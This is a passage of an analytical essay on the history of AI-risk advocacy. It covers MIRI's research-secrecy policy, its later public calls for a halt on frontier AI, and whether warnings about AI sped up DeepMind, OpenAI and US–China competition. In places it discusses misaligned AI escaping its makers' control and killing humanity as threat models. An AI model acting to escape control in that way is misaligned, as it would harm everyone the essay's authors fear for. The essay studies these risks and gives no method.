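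But the results might instead resemble probability theory, which cannot sort pictures of cats by itself but was central to discovering the machine-learning methods that can. Soares thought it was very hard to predict what a given insight would lead to five or ten years later, so he favoured delay, perhaps for a very long time. He added that the danger would be smaller if advanced AI was already close, because MIRI's ideas would have less time to influence how anyone built it, but he did not want to rely on that.

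He also argued that secrecy helps people think. Researchers who expected to publish were avoiding ideas that might have dangerous uses, and he suspected that many of the best ideas were among them. Researchers at MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone understood that the discussions would stay private, reported thinking more freely. This is plausible, but the evidence is the researchers' own impressions, including his.

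Some of Soares's reasons for keeping MIRI's research private had little to do with danger. MIRI wanted to work quickly, and explaining half-formed ideas takes time. He compared its work to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electromagnetism, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations.

None of these reasons concerns armies or terrorists. Axios reported the policy alongside a debate about malicious uses of AI, but said MIRI was worried about progress towards "an unchecked super-intelligent machine". The policy is therefore good evidence that MIRI feared speeding up AI, but not that it feared describing AI as a weapon.

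In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the non-public research project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". The project had looked for new foundations for AI that would be easier to align than systems trained by gradient descent, the standard method of improving a model through many small adjustments. He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. Soares had expected the secrecy policy to speed up research considerably, but any speedup it brought was too small. This does not prove that the secrecy was a mistake, because he could not have known in 2018 which ideas would fail.

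### Objections to keeping quiet

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, making it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, get criticism from visitors and show donors that the work deserved their money. He said that these drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, and that it could do so in 2018 only because it had more money and was putting less effort into outreach.

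Other people worried that they could not check MIRI's reasoning. *a quick list of some problems in ai alignment as a field* says that MIRI was the default place to donate or apply for anyone who cared about AI safety, but that in some research areas "nobody really knows what they've tried and failed/succeeded at". Outsiders might waste years on an approach that MIRI had already abandoned, and they could not tell whether it had a good reason for doing so.

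Soares replied that outsiders were not losing much, because few of them cared about the questions that excited MIRI, and people who had read its papers often badly misunderstood why it was doing the research. He accepted that a few like-minded researchers elsewhere would lose something real, and he invited them to get in touch or join. His reply addresses what outsiders would lose better than it addresses the criticism MIRI would lose. If careful readers keep misunderstanding a research programme, the programme may be flawed, and secrecy makes that harder to discover.

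Silence can also prolong disagreements about how dangerous AI is. Some designs for advanced AI would be much easier to align than others, so two researchers may give very different odds of catastrophe only because they have different designs in mind. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* argues that people avoid describing these designs for fear of helping someone build them, and that this "massively hampers the alignment discussion".

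The complaint that discretion denies the public a say applies mostly to strategy. Few people expect a say in an unpublished theorem, but a race between states to build AI would affect everyone. In the late 1970s, the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* used a similar argument to justify a much riskier disclosure. According to Bostrom and colleagues, probably only four governments then knew how a hydrogen bomb worked. The staff pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed secrecy let a small security elite make nuclear policy without proper scrutiny. They accepted that publishing it might help other countries get the bomb.

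A defender of discretion can reply that nobody can ask the public whether to reveal a secret without revealing it. That argument is good when the secret is how a bomb works, but much weaker for arms races, because people can debate how to avoid one without learning how to build anything. Scientists can also pause dangerous work without hiding it. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different sources until they had discussed the risks together, and the pause held until they met at Asilomar in California the following February.

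The damage to trust is harder to measure. One angry reader of Tomasik's essay accused LessWrong of a "cultural fetish" for plotting in secret, and said its members cared more about belonging to a conspiracy than about making AI safe. This was unfair to Tomasik, because Miller's fictional president had provoked the outburst. Still, people who learn that a group has been deciding what they should hear may well react the same way.

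The best argument for staying silent is that people can still publish later, but can't take back what they have published. Soares made a version of this argument when he said that MIRI would be better able to judge in future what to release and to whom. But he also admitted that delay leaves other researchers less time to build on a result and makes it more likely that someone will waste effort rediscovering it. Delaying a warning to governments also makes it less useful, because they need time to negotiate.

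It matters a lot whether people know that somebody is keeping quiet. MIRI announced its policy, so donors and colleagues could take it into account. Tomasik's fallback would have worked only if officials did not suspect another reason, and they would have had more cause to feel deceived when they found out.

### MIRI turns to blunt warnings

In 2018 Soares wrote that MIRI was "simply and only" trying to make progress on alignment research, and was leaving persuasion to others. By 2024 it had put policy and communications ahead of that research, and wanted to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) worldwide. In its end-of-year update, quoted in *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, MIRI said an extinction-level catastrophe was "extremely likely" unless governments together suspended frontier AI research.

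The paper was aimed mainly at policymakers and their staff, but also at their advisers, "particularly those with experience in national security". In 2013, Tomasik's friend had worried about these same groups taking AI seriously.

Several people advised MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic and to avoid losing credibility by sounding strange. MIRI decided against this. It argued that many other organisations were already being diplomatic, and that many of their employees agreed with MIRI in private but gave the public a watered-down message. It also thought audiences know when someone is manipulating them. Most importantly, it thought only "the full unvarnished message" would persuade anyone to take measures as drastic as those it was asking for. It asked people who had understood the danger for years but kept silent to start talking to their friends and families.

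If MIRI was right about what people said in private, those people's caution had hidden something everyone needed to know. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that someone who can't hold a vote should imagine how the others would vote, which is difficult when the others don't say what they think.

MIRI may also have been the outlier. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* notes that MIRI's leaders put the chance of doom above 90%, much higher than almost everyone else who has thought seriously about the subject. If one group demands a shutdown while others say alignment is achievable, the public may conclude that the experts are confused and ignore them all. That risk is real, but MIRI presented its view as its own, so listeners could compare it with other people's. They could not have done that if MIRI had softened its message to match the rest.

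In its stated reasons, MIRI did not address the old fear that warnings might start a race. By 2024 governments were already interested in AI, so there was much less to gain by staying silent. MIRI still did not present AI as a weapon. Its central message to policymakers was that misaligned machines smarter than humans would kill everyone, including the policymakers' own children.

MIRI still used some discretion about what it said in public. When it reviewed its communications team's work in 2024, it wrote that some of the work "requires discretion or timing", and it put off discussing at least one large project.

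## Whether warnings sped up AI development in companies and states

Anyone who believes MIRI's warning to policymakers also learns that machines smarter than humans are possible and that no army could resist them. A LessWrong reader noticed this problem in 2013, complaining in a comment on *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* that nobody can warn of AI's dangers without "bragging of their power". The reader wondered whether a warning would make a dangerous AI more or less likely, and could not decide whether to support or oppose AI research. Persuading responsible people to stay out of the field might only leave it to irresponsible ones. The reader eventually thought it safe to warn anyone who already showed an interest in AI. This is a sensible rule, but it is hard to follow in a bestseller, which also reaches people who had shown no such interest.

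### A prize that nobody can hold

Yudkowsky argues that a machine nobody can control is not worth racing for. In a March 2023 TIME article, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wrote that China would have to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage, because the technology "can have no true owner" and would kill Americans and Chinese alike. He advised, "Frame nothing as a conflict between national interests," and called anyone who talked of arms races a fool.

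Logically, a warning that AI will escape its makers' control should discourage them from racing to build it. But the reader has to accept both that AI will be enormously powerful and that its makers won't be able to control it. For someone who accepts only the claim about power, the warning is a reason to build AI.

A hypothetical minister is deciding whether to fund an AI programme. With invented numbers, the programme costs 5, success is worth 100 and a catastrophe does 1,000 in damage. At first she gives powerful AI a 2% chance of working and has never thought about catastrophes, so she expects a return of only 2 and says no. Then a warning convinces her that the chance is 50%. If she ignores the rest of the warning, the programme is worth 50 − 5 = 45 and she says yes. If she also accepts a 10% risk that a working system escapes control, it is worth 0.5 × (90 − 100) − 5 = −10 and she says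 no. The warning therefore leads her to fund the programme if she puts the risk of escape below about 8%.

Yudkowsky put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 99%, according to TIME (2023). Nobody who shared that estimate would build such an AI, but a government minister who discounted it to 5% would. If she also expected a rival to build it regardless, even a high estimate might not stop her, because she would face the catastrophe either way. At least one person discussing the article online reasoned roughly this way, replying that AI was a weapon their side had to have to avoid defeat.

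In his article, Yudkowsky wanted governments to be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and to accept some risk of nuclear war to stop dangerous training runs. He meant this as enforcement on behalf of everyone, but a government threatened with such a strike could easily mistake it for a conflict between national interests.

The article came up at a White House press briefing, so by 2023 a blunt warning could reach the government within days. But the main AI companies already existed by then, and the case against the early advocates is strongest where it concerns those companies.

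### DeepMind's first investor

Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) claims that people who warn of extinction are among the AI industry's biggest champions. Critics who make this charge usually begin with DeepMind, which Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010 to build AI as general as a human mind.

In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai cites an article that traces Legg's interest in general AI to a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. But Yudkowsky did not yet think AI was dangerous then, as AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out in reply, so the talk was not a warning.

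Legg himself credits Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He told TIME that he first put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50% after reading it while working as a software engineer. He took the forecast seriously enough to begin a doctorate in 2003, and he met Hassabis in 2009, when both were researchers at University College London. Legg gave this account more than twenty years after he read the book, and it explains only his forecast. He could have both read the book and heard the talk, but neither story has him learning about general AI from someone who was trying to prevent it.

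The money came more directly through Yudkowsky's circle. According to LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel at the annual conference that Yudkowsky hosted and Thiel funded, and secured his backing there. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, adds that Thiel donated to Yudkowsky's institute and that Jaan Tallinn, another donor to the movement, was also a critical early investor. Wei Dai looked online for Yudkowsky's reasons for making the introduction and found none.

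Thiel became interested in AI without needing a warning. He had helped start the conference with Yudkowsky and Kurzweil in 2006. According to *Book review*, a discussion of the DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine*, he was comfortable investing in DeepMind in 2010 partly because general AI was such a contrarian bet. By late 2012 he had stopped adding to his investment because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream for him. Google bought it in 2014.

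Hassabis and Legg wanted to build general AI before they had Thiel's money, so being introduced to him can't have given them the idea, but it may well have decided whether they could start in 2010 or had to wait. Few investors would have funded such work then, so a small sum from a sympathetic source mattered more than its size suggests. A strict rule about what to say in public would not have stopped any of this, because it came about through two people meeting at a conference.

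Meanwhile, a large part of the AI boom was starting elsewhere. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students in Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network, and Google bought their company the following year. The warnings played no part in Hinton's work. According to TIME, he had dismissed Legg's forecast and changed his mind only in 2023.

### OpenAI and the fear of Google

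The warnings had more to do with OpenAI. In *The end is nigh*, Alton reports that Sam Altman, its chief executive, credited Yudkowsky as "critical in the decision" to start the company. Yudkowsky wanted to shut OpenAI down, and Altman may have enjoyed giving him the credit. Altman also made the remark years after the decision, so it would be weak evidence on its own.

The sequence of events supports the claim that warnings sped up AI development. Landau-Taylor recounts that Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on AI safety at a 2015 conference held by the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks. Within months, both had helped found OpenAI.

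In a May 2015 email later released in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman told Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was almost certainly no. He thought it would therefore be better if someone other than Google got there first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the benefit of the world. OpenAI used milder language in its public announcement that December, but it also described the great harm that human-level AI could do and the need for a leading laboratory that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests.

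Altman had heard that AI was dangerous, believed it, and concluded that he should build it before a less trustworthy rival did. The officers at West Point had reasoned the same way about China. OpenAI's founders worried about dictatorship as well as misalignment. In 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote to Musk that the point of OpenAI was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and they worried that either Hassabis or Musk himself might become the dictator. They feared a company gaining a decisive lead in AI, much as others feared a state gaining one.

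OpenAI is therefore the best evidence that a warning can start a race, and it suggests that warnings do so largely by raising the question of who will hold the power. The warnings were not the only reason for the company's founding, since Google's purchase of DeepMind had given Altman and Musk a rival to worry about and neural networks had begun to succeed. But without the belief that AI might be both decisive and deadly, they would have had little apparent reason to set up a nonprofit to compete with Google when hardly anybody expected to make money from general AI.

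No one knows how much this sped up AI development. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Google might have turned it into a product more slowly without competition from OpenAI, whose ChatGPT made other companies hurry. I think the difference could be a few months, or a few years at most.

The movement also helped AI companies through funding and recruiting, which more caution in describing AI would not have prevented. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the advocates, directed $30 million to OpenAI, and the foundation's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. From 2015 the leaders of AI laboratories spoke and recruited at conferences for effective altruists, people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. Landau-Taylor counts this recruiting among the movement's main contributions to AI progress,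 and says that leading advocates have since regretted their part in launching the laboratories.

### The plan and the publicity

Wei Dai argues that MIRI planned around 2013 to build a world-altering AI itself, and that this "predictably inspired others" such as DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race. When a group warns that a technology could end the world and then tries to build it, other confident groups have an excuse to do the same. Dai argues that the plan also made it very hard for anyone calling for a pause to attract attention or money.

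Byrnes answered that Wei Dai had conflated two of Yudkowsky's decisions, to try to build a safe AI and to tell everyone how important AI was. Yudkowsky could have done either without the other. Byrnes doubted that trying to build a safe AI sped anything up, because he thought Hassabis probably saw MIRI as a safety outfit and expected it to fail to build anything powerful. DeepMind's research also went in a very different technical direction. Byrnes had not been around at the time, and he described his comment as about three-quarters honest opinion and one-quarter devil's advocacy.

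The emails between Altman and Musk support Byrnes on this point. The two men wanted to beat Google, and a small charity in Berkeley did not threaten anyone's lead.

Byrnes's distinction does not rebut the more serious accusation, that publicity about AI risk brought advanced AI closer. He granted that there was a strong case for this, at least on first inspection. The publicity had also helped create the field of alignment research, and he had mixed feelings about the balance. By default he still favoured publicity, because people whose lives are at risk ought to hear about it. Wei Dai is in a weak position to disagree, since in 2004 he urged Yudkowsky's institute to put more resources into "highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI".

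### Governments that did not notice

Governments reacted much more slowly than entrepreneurs. One reader who answered Tomasik in 2013 thought governments might overlook AI until it was too late, since most were only starting to notice the internet and probably employed nobody to watch for a dangerous AI.

This held up well for almost a decade. In October 2016, two years after *Superintelligence* became a bestseller, a White House report on the future of AI discussed superintelligent machines but concluded that long-term worries about them should have little effect on current policy. So the American government had heard the warning, including its claims about how powerful AI could become, and set it aside.

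At the end of 2021, Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting tools, was still puzzled that governments seemed not to mind several companies openly saying they meant to build artificial general intelligence. He expected that someone would intervene if a company announced that it was building a private nuclear arsenal, or software that could break into any computer on Earth. Yet a firm with a real lead in general AI might be able to hack weapons systems and dominate vital parts of the economy, and people had been saying so in books for years.

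Gooen guessed that officials saw the companies' claims as overconfident marketing. One person who replied to him compared general AI with colonies on Mars, cheap fusion power and private currencies, which ambitious companies were also promising without causing much alarm in government. Gooen added that official indifference could end quickly, particularly in the United States.

He was writing about general AI, but by then governments had become very interested in ordinary AI. Tomasik's friend had worried that talk of superintelligence would get governments interested. Instead, they became interested because of face recognition, drones and computer chips, and ignored superintelligence almost completely.

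### AlphaGo and a sales pitch

In July 2017, China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 at Go, a board game with a long history in China. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told the New York Times in 2017 that the match had made a profound impression on Chinese politicians. AlphaGo also beat the top Chinese player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, but a national plan takes longer than two months to write, so the match against Lee more likely prompted it.

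If the professors were right, DeepMind's televised Go victory over Lee Sedol was enough to draw the Chinese government's attention to AI, without any written warnings of catastrophe. The advocates contributed only indirectly, through a conference that helped DeepMind find its first investor six years before the match.

American alarm followed the Chinese plan, and companies soon learned to use that alarm. Transformer, citing the New Yorker, reports that in 2017 Altman asked American intelligence officials for billions of dollars in public money, saying OpenAI needed it to keep pace with an "AGI Manhattan Project" already under way in China. One official concluded that this was only a sales pitch. Two years earlier, Altman had used nearly the same phrase for the project he wanted to start.

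Others argued against restrictions or for more military spending on AI. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as face recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell software and data services to the military, pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget. The Pentagon's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts, including one worth $249 million for Scale in 2022.

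This doesn't prove that lobbying raised the budget, since China's plan was real and generals could have read about it themselves. But unlike Yudkowsky, the lobbyists had an audience in Congress and products to sell. Transformer is also an interested party. Its main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for some of the policy work the article describes. The article discloses this and criticises that work as well as the companies, which makes it more believable.

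### Chip controls and a new Manhattan Project

The advocates' influence is easiest to see in US restrictions on computer chips. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. Transformer, relying on a report in WIRED, names Jason Matheny as one of a handful of officials who did the key work on the restrictions. Matheny had studied existential risk at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and worked for Schmidt's commission.

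ChatGPT came out a month after the chip restrictions, so it can't have triggered them. But OpenAI had released GPT-3, an earlier language model, in 2020, and the field's progress had startled people who followed it closely. The restrictions were partly a response to the belief that whoever built general AI first would gain an irreversible lead. People who had taken the early warnings seriously had reached positions of power, and one result was a policy that treated AI as a contest between nations. But the rivalry was already five years old when they joined it, and ordinary military worries about China would have supported some kind of chip restrictions without them.

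After ChatGPT, the advocates become hard to separate from the companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, published "Situational Awareness" in 2024. In it he told Americans that AI was a decisive strategic technology and that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He wanted a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and electrical power to beat China. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund to invest in energy companies, chips and data centres, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He kept the early advocates' idea of an intelligence explosion but dropped their caution about saying who might win it.

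In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach general AI. This is almost exactly what Tomasik's friend had feared eleven years earlier. The commission worried about China and hardly at all about misalignment. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, was an adviser to the head of Palantir. ChatGPT had already shown what language models could do, so commissioners didn't need Bostrom to convince them that AI was important, although the idea that the first country to build general AI would win for good still sounded much like his.

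The recommendation looks odd given Transformer's account of China. China's main AI blueprint focuses on spreading AI through the economy and does not mention general AI or superintelligence. The central planning agency has compared AI with the steam engine and electricity. The government had made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a Chinese Manhattan Project would require. Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that want to build general AI, had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

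In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, a well-known risk advocate who runs the Center for AI Safety, tried using the weapon framing to argue against the race. He wrote "Superintelligence Strategy" with Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They compared superintelligence with nuclear weapons and argued that a state making a bid for dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, through cyberattacks or other means. An American Manhattan Project, they argued, would therefore invite attacks and escalation. This seemed to conflict with the full-page ad Wang had bought in The Washington Post two months earlier, which told President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

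The administration adopted the idea of an AI race but not the belief that general AI was imminent. It opened its 2025 AI Action Plan by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. But Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent general AI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For officials like him, winning meant getting the world to use American chips and software. The race language still did some harm. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out, and a Chinese participant there pointed out that its first line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

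China had been guarding some of its technology for years by then. In August 2020 it revised its list of technologies that companies need a licence to export, adding several kinds of AI, including the methods that apps use to recommend content to each user. At the time, the American government was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of TikTok, which depends on such methods. The dispute over TikTok is the most obvious trigger for the revision, which would have had little to do with warnings about misalignment.

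Of these decisions, people from the risk community influenced the chip restrictions the most and China's 2017 plan the least. Company lobbying played a part in nearly all the American decisions, and all of them followed visible progress in AI.

### What a persuaded government would do

Landau-Taylor thinks the worst is still to come. He belonged to the LessWrong community from 2012 to about 2016. He recalls asking two of its leaders in 2013, one of them the head of MIRI, why they expected publicity about AI risk to help when it might inspire people to build the dangerous AI. Both already knew the arms-race argument and agreed it was entirely plausible that publicity would make matters worse, but neither offered a reason to think the benefits were larger or seemed very interested in the question.

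This account is one man's memory of a conversation twelve years earlier, in an essay attacking the people he spoke to. If it is accurate, some of the advocates understood the risk of bragging and went ahead anyway. He adds that the arms-race argument of 2013 was wrong only in being too grand. By his account, everyone had imagined a contest with foreign powers on the scale of the space race, but American companies ended up competing for profit instead.

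His prediction about governments follows from this. Campaigners are now telling the American state that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous to leave to private companies. If they succeed, he argues, the state will develop AI for military purposes, as it has done with every powerful technology for a century. The same researchers would do the same work for military laboratories. He also argues that slowing AI down would not help, because American institutions are getting less competent and would handle the critical moment worse in 2035 than in 2025.

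The pattern does not hold in every case. President Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme in 1969, although it had produced working weapons. But the pattern is common enough to worry about, and biological weapons had drawbacks for the country holding them that an obedient AI would not have.

Events since January 2025 fit the prediction only in part. The Pentagon is buying more AI, and the government is helping the industry move faster. But companies still do the research. Landau-Taylor feared what a government would do once the advocates had convinced it, whereas the Trump administration officials who chose to race in 2025 dismissed the idea that general AI was imminent.

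When Ben Pace posted Landau-Taylor's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* on LessWrong, he called it the best sociological account he had seen of the movement's last decade, though he disagreed with much of it. Several readers there objected that Landau-Taylor had misunderstood what the time gained by slowing AI down was for. Most people who wanted to slow it down hoped to use that time for technical work on alignment, which accumulates even while institutions decay. A reader on the EA Forum added that a dangerous technology will probably do some lesser damage first, and that slower development leaves more time to notice and fix the mistakes.

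These are good answers to his case against delay. They do nothing to show that a persuaded government would choose delay.

One LessWrong reader suggested that soldiers might be safer builders than entrepreneurs, because they are used to thinking about adversaries and do not have a culture of moving fast and breaking things. The reader thought only that it was not obvious which would be safer. Another calculated that the world was spending about $0.1 billion a year on AI safety and $200 billion on making AI more capable. A government that began to care about both could multiply the safety budget many times over, but could hardly do the same for capabilities spending, which was already close to the budgets of some armed forces.

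Raising safety spending a hundredfold would cost about $10 billion a year, the same as raising capabilities spending by 5%. That arithmetic is right, but alignment research does not grow in proportion to spending. Elsewhere in the discussion, Pace judged that the number of people working on alignment had already grown about a hundredfold, and that most of them were avoiding the hard part of the problem.

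Another person proposed telling the government that it was in a race to solve alignment, because whoever solved it first would win "the future of the galaxy". This might persuade a defence ministry to pay for safety research, but it fully adopts the weapon framing, since a would-be conqueror also needs an aligned AI.

A defender of the policy groups replied that most of them were not asking for a pause. They wanted more openness from AI companies, more safety research, the groundwork for international agreements and slower progress in China. The last goal somewhat supports Landau-Taylor's argument, because a group that asks the US government to slow China's progress is already taking part in the competition between the two countries.

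One reader, who saw nothing new in the essay's main point, remarked in passing that "concerns around military application" were the reason the movement had mostly stayed away from governments until two or three years earlier, which would be 2022 or 2023. By then Schmidt's commission had already asked for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and Palantir and Scale had been making the case to Congress on their own initiative.

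## How far discretion, and not risk estimates, explains the emphasis on misalignment

The LessWrong reader who thought military worries had kept the movement away from governments gave no source and did not claim to have made the decision. Many people have guessed why the early advocates wrote mostly about misalignment. The advocates' own accounts of their reasons, especially private ones, are better evidence, and so is what they did once some of those reasons no longer applied.

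A motive stated at the time is usually better evidence than one recalled later, and an outsider's inference is weaker evidence than either.

### Six possible reasons

At least five factors besides discretion could explain the emphasis on misalignment. The advocates may have thought misalignment was more likely and worse than the use of AI as a weapon. They may have wanted to keep out of politics, or they may have been technical people writing for other technical people. MIRI also hoped at one time to build a safe AI itself, which would have made attention from governments unwelcome. And some advocates doubted that governments would respond well to a warning.

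Each reason would have left different traces:

| Main reason | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Misalignment seemed likelier and worse | The same ranking in private as in public, and no change once states were racing |
| Fear of the effects of weapon talk | Private worries that never reached print, no publications on arms races, and more talk of weapons once silence had become pointless |
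| Dislike of politics | Silence about harmless political questions too |
| A technical audience | A preference for problems that mathematicians can work on |
| MIRI's plan to build a safe AI | A new attitude to governments once MIRI gave up the plan |
| Low opinion of governments | Little effort to warn officials about anything, including accidents |

Shulman, Armstrong and Bostrom all discussed arms races in their publications, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, included one in a public history of ideas about AI risk. Under the year 1966, Muehlhauser (2012) listed the idea that a military arms race for superintelligence could speed up a takeover by machines, and credited it to the novel *Colossus*. He would hardly have done that if he had wanted people to forget the idea. If discretion had an effect, it was on how much attention the advocates gave the subject.

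### "There is nothing to fight over"

The earliest clear statement of motive comes from an argument about this subject. In May 2003 Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, criticised Yudkowsky's institute for neglecting politics. He expected corporations to build AIs that valued profit and governments to build AIs that valued political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement could make them protect everybody else. Yudkowsky (2003) replied on a public mailing list that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that "the problem is people doing it by accident."

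His stated motive was an estimate of the risk. He thought a government that tried to build an AI to serve its own power would fail, because the AI "would not hear what they thought they had said." Such a government might destroy the world if it had enough computing power and too little understanding, but could not conquer it. He therefore described people who fought over an AI's values as "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide."

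Yudkowsky also found it hard to believe that anyone skilled enough to build a controllable AI would use it for something so "small and mean". He made a similar assumption about terrorists a year later. This assumption is the weakest part of his case, but he may still have emphasized misalignment because he believed it.

Hibbard had also warned that wealthy organisations would hire researchers or buy their breakthroughs, and that governments might seize the research and forbid anyone to publish it. Yudkowsky replied that his institute was a nonprofit and that he was not for sale. He gave no specific answer about seizure, which might suggest discretion. But he explained at length why he thought Hibbard had the wrong picture of AI, and he did not object to Hibbard's discussing military AI in public.

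The exchange also gives some support to the idea that he disliked politics. Hibbard quoted *Creating Friendly AI*, in which Yudkowsky had predicted that any AI regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". Yudkowsky replied with a technical reason for his doubts. He said he could not write rules that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood the problem well enough to write the rules themselves. He was prepared to dismiss as "ordinary politics" powerful programs that could not rapidly improve themselves.

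Hibbard drew a harsher conclusion in *SIAI critique*, his index of the debate, where he accused the institute of contempt for the democratic process and said it reminded him of debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. This was an outsider's inference, and Hibbard was a party to the dispute. He also noted that the institute had asked him to draft an enforceable regulation for safe AI, which suggests that its members did not entirely dismiss regulation.

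### A meeting in October 2013

If discretion was the decisive reason for emphasizing misalignment, the advocates should have talked about AI risk differently among themselves than in public. On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed MIRI's strategy with three critics. One was Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of GiveWell, who later directed large sums to AI safety. The others were Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, a biophysics researcher who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published a 62-page transcript of the discussion.

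The conversation was only half private, because the participants were recording it. MIRI also edited the text, partly to keep some content private. If anyone had warned against letting generals hear something, the editors might well have cut the warning.

Misuse came up when Yudkowsky asked whether a fully transparent machine that worked exactly as its owner wanted could still go wrong. Karnofsky answered that it obviously could, "if the wrong person gets their hands on it". Yudkowsky replied, "Okay, any other ways?" and the conversation moved on. Nobody denied the danger, but it didn't seem to interest them.

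MIRI's (2014) summary of the meeting listed twelve disagreements, including how hard it would be to build an AI that only answers questions and whether academics could do useful work on Friendly AI. None concerned armies, terrorists or arms races. Judging by the published text, the advocates ranked the dangers the same way at the meeting as they did in print.

Later in the meeting, Karnofsky suggested something close to weapon framing as a safety measure. He said it was not hard to get powerful people to support caution once someone pointed out that a technology could have military or national security implications. This was an obvious opening for anyone who feared starting a race, but Yudkowsky objected that he was not sure it could be done at all, let alone productively. He thought recognised leaders in AI might get a $100 million project if they made a fuss about needing AI against terrorists,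 but he was less sure that anyone could explain Friendly AI to politicians.

Yudkowsky believed that describing AI as a weapon could attract government money, but he did not propose doing so. Perhaps he thought it too obvious to mention that an AI project against terrorists would speed up AI without making it safer. That would be a form of discretion, but the doubt he expressed was about what politicians could understand.

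Muehlhauser did state a motive for secrecy. He said some of the real disagreement was over whether researchers could work on the problem in public, because somebody would use knowledge about Friendly AI to build an ordinary, unsafe AI. Yudkowsky added that only about 10% of the work concerned the AI's goals, and the other 90% was building an AI to an unusually rigorous standard. On that estimate, most of what MIRI learned could also help a careless builder. The same worry later led MIRI to keep its research private, and it is unrelated to how the public imagines AI.

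Muehlhauser also explained why he had moved from strategy research to technical research at the start of 2013. He said technical work attracted cleverer people and more attention from academics. He also expected some strategic insights to come only from trying to build the systems. Other groups, including FHI, were by then doing the strategic work.

These stated motives are fairly mundane. Yudkowsky wanted problems "crisp" enough to hand to mathematicians, and a war between states is not that kind of problem. The choice of audience therefore explains some of MIRI's silence on arms races in those years, without assuming that anyone was afraid to discuss them. It also affected whom MIRI hired. When MIRI (2024) announced its shift to policy work, one reader wondered whether staff recruited largely for technical knowledge could do it.

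### A ranking by permanence

The advocates' ranking of disasters came partly from what they valued rather than how likely they thought each one was. In January 2014 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser talked to Karnofsky again. The full transcript, MIRI's *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), describes Karnofsky's pie charts for bioterrorism and climate change. In each, a tiny slice stood for extinction and the rest for lesser global catastrophes. Yudkowsky did not disagree with either chart. But he cared mainly about whether intelligent life would eventually spread to other galaxies, and he pointed out that a 90% chance of preventing that is ninety times as bad as a 1% chance.

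Suppose, with invented numbers, that terrorists and misaligned AI each have a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe, and that 1% of the terrorist catastrophes and 90% of the AI catastrophes would be permanent. Terrorists would then have a 0.1% chance of destroying the long-term future, and misaligned AI would have a 9% chance. Someone could therefore treat misalignment as ninety times as important as terrorism while thinking the two equally likely to cause a catastrophe.

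Karnofsky doubted that the distinction between permanent and recoverable catastrophes mattered so much, because any unprecedented disaster might permanently put civilisation on a worse course. If 20% of terrorist catastrophes were permanent, misalignment would be only four and a half times as important as terrorism. The arithmetic also explains the advocates' lack of interest in terrorists much better than any lack of interest in states, because a dictatorship that used AI to stay in power forever would also be a permanent catastrophe.

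The three men discussed bioterrorism in a conversation they knew was being recorded, and MIRI then published it, so there was evidently no general ban on mentioning terrorists.

### Would governments respond?

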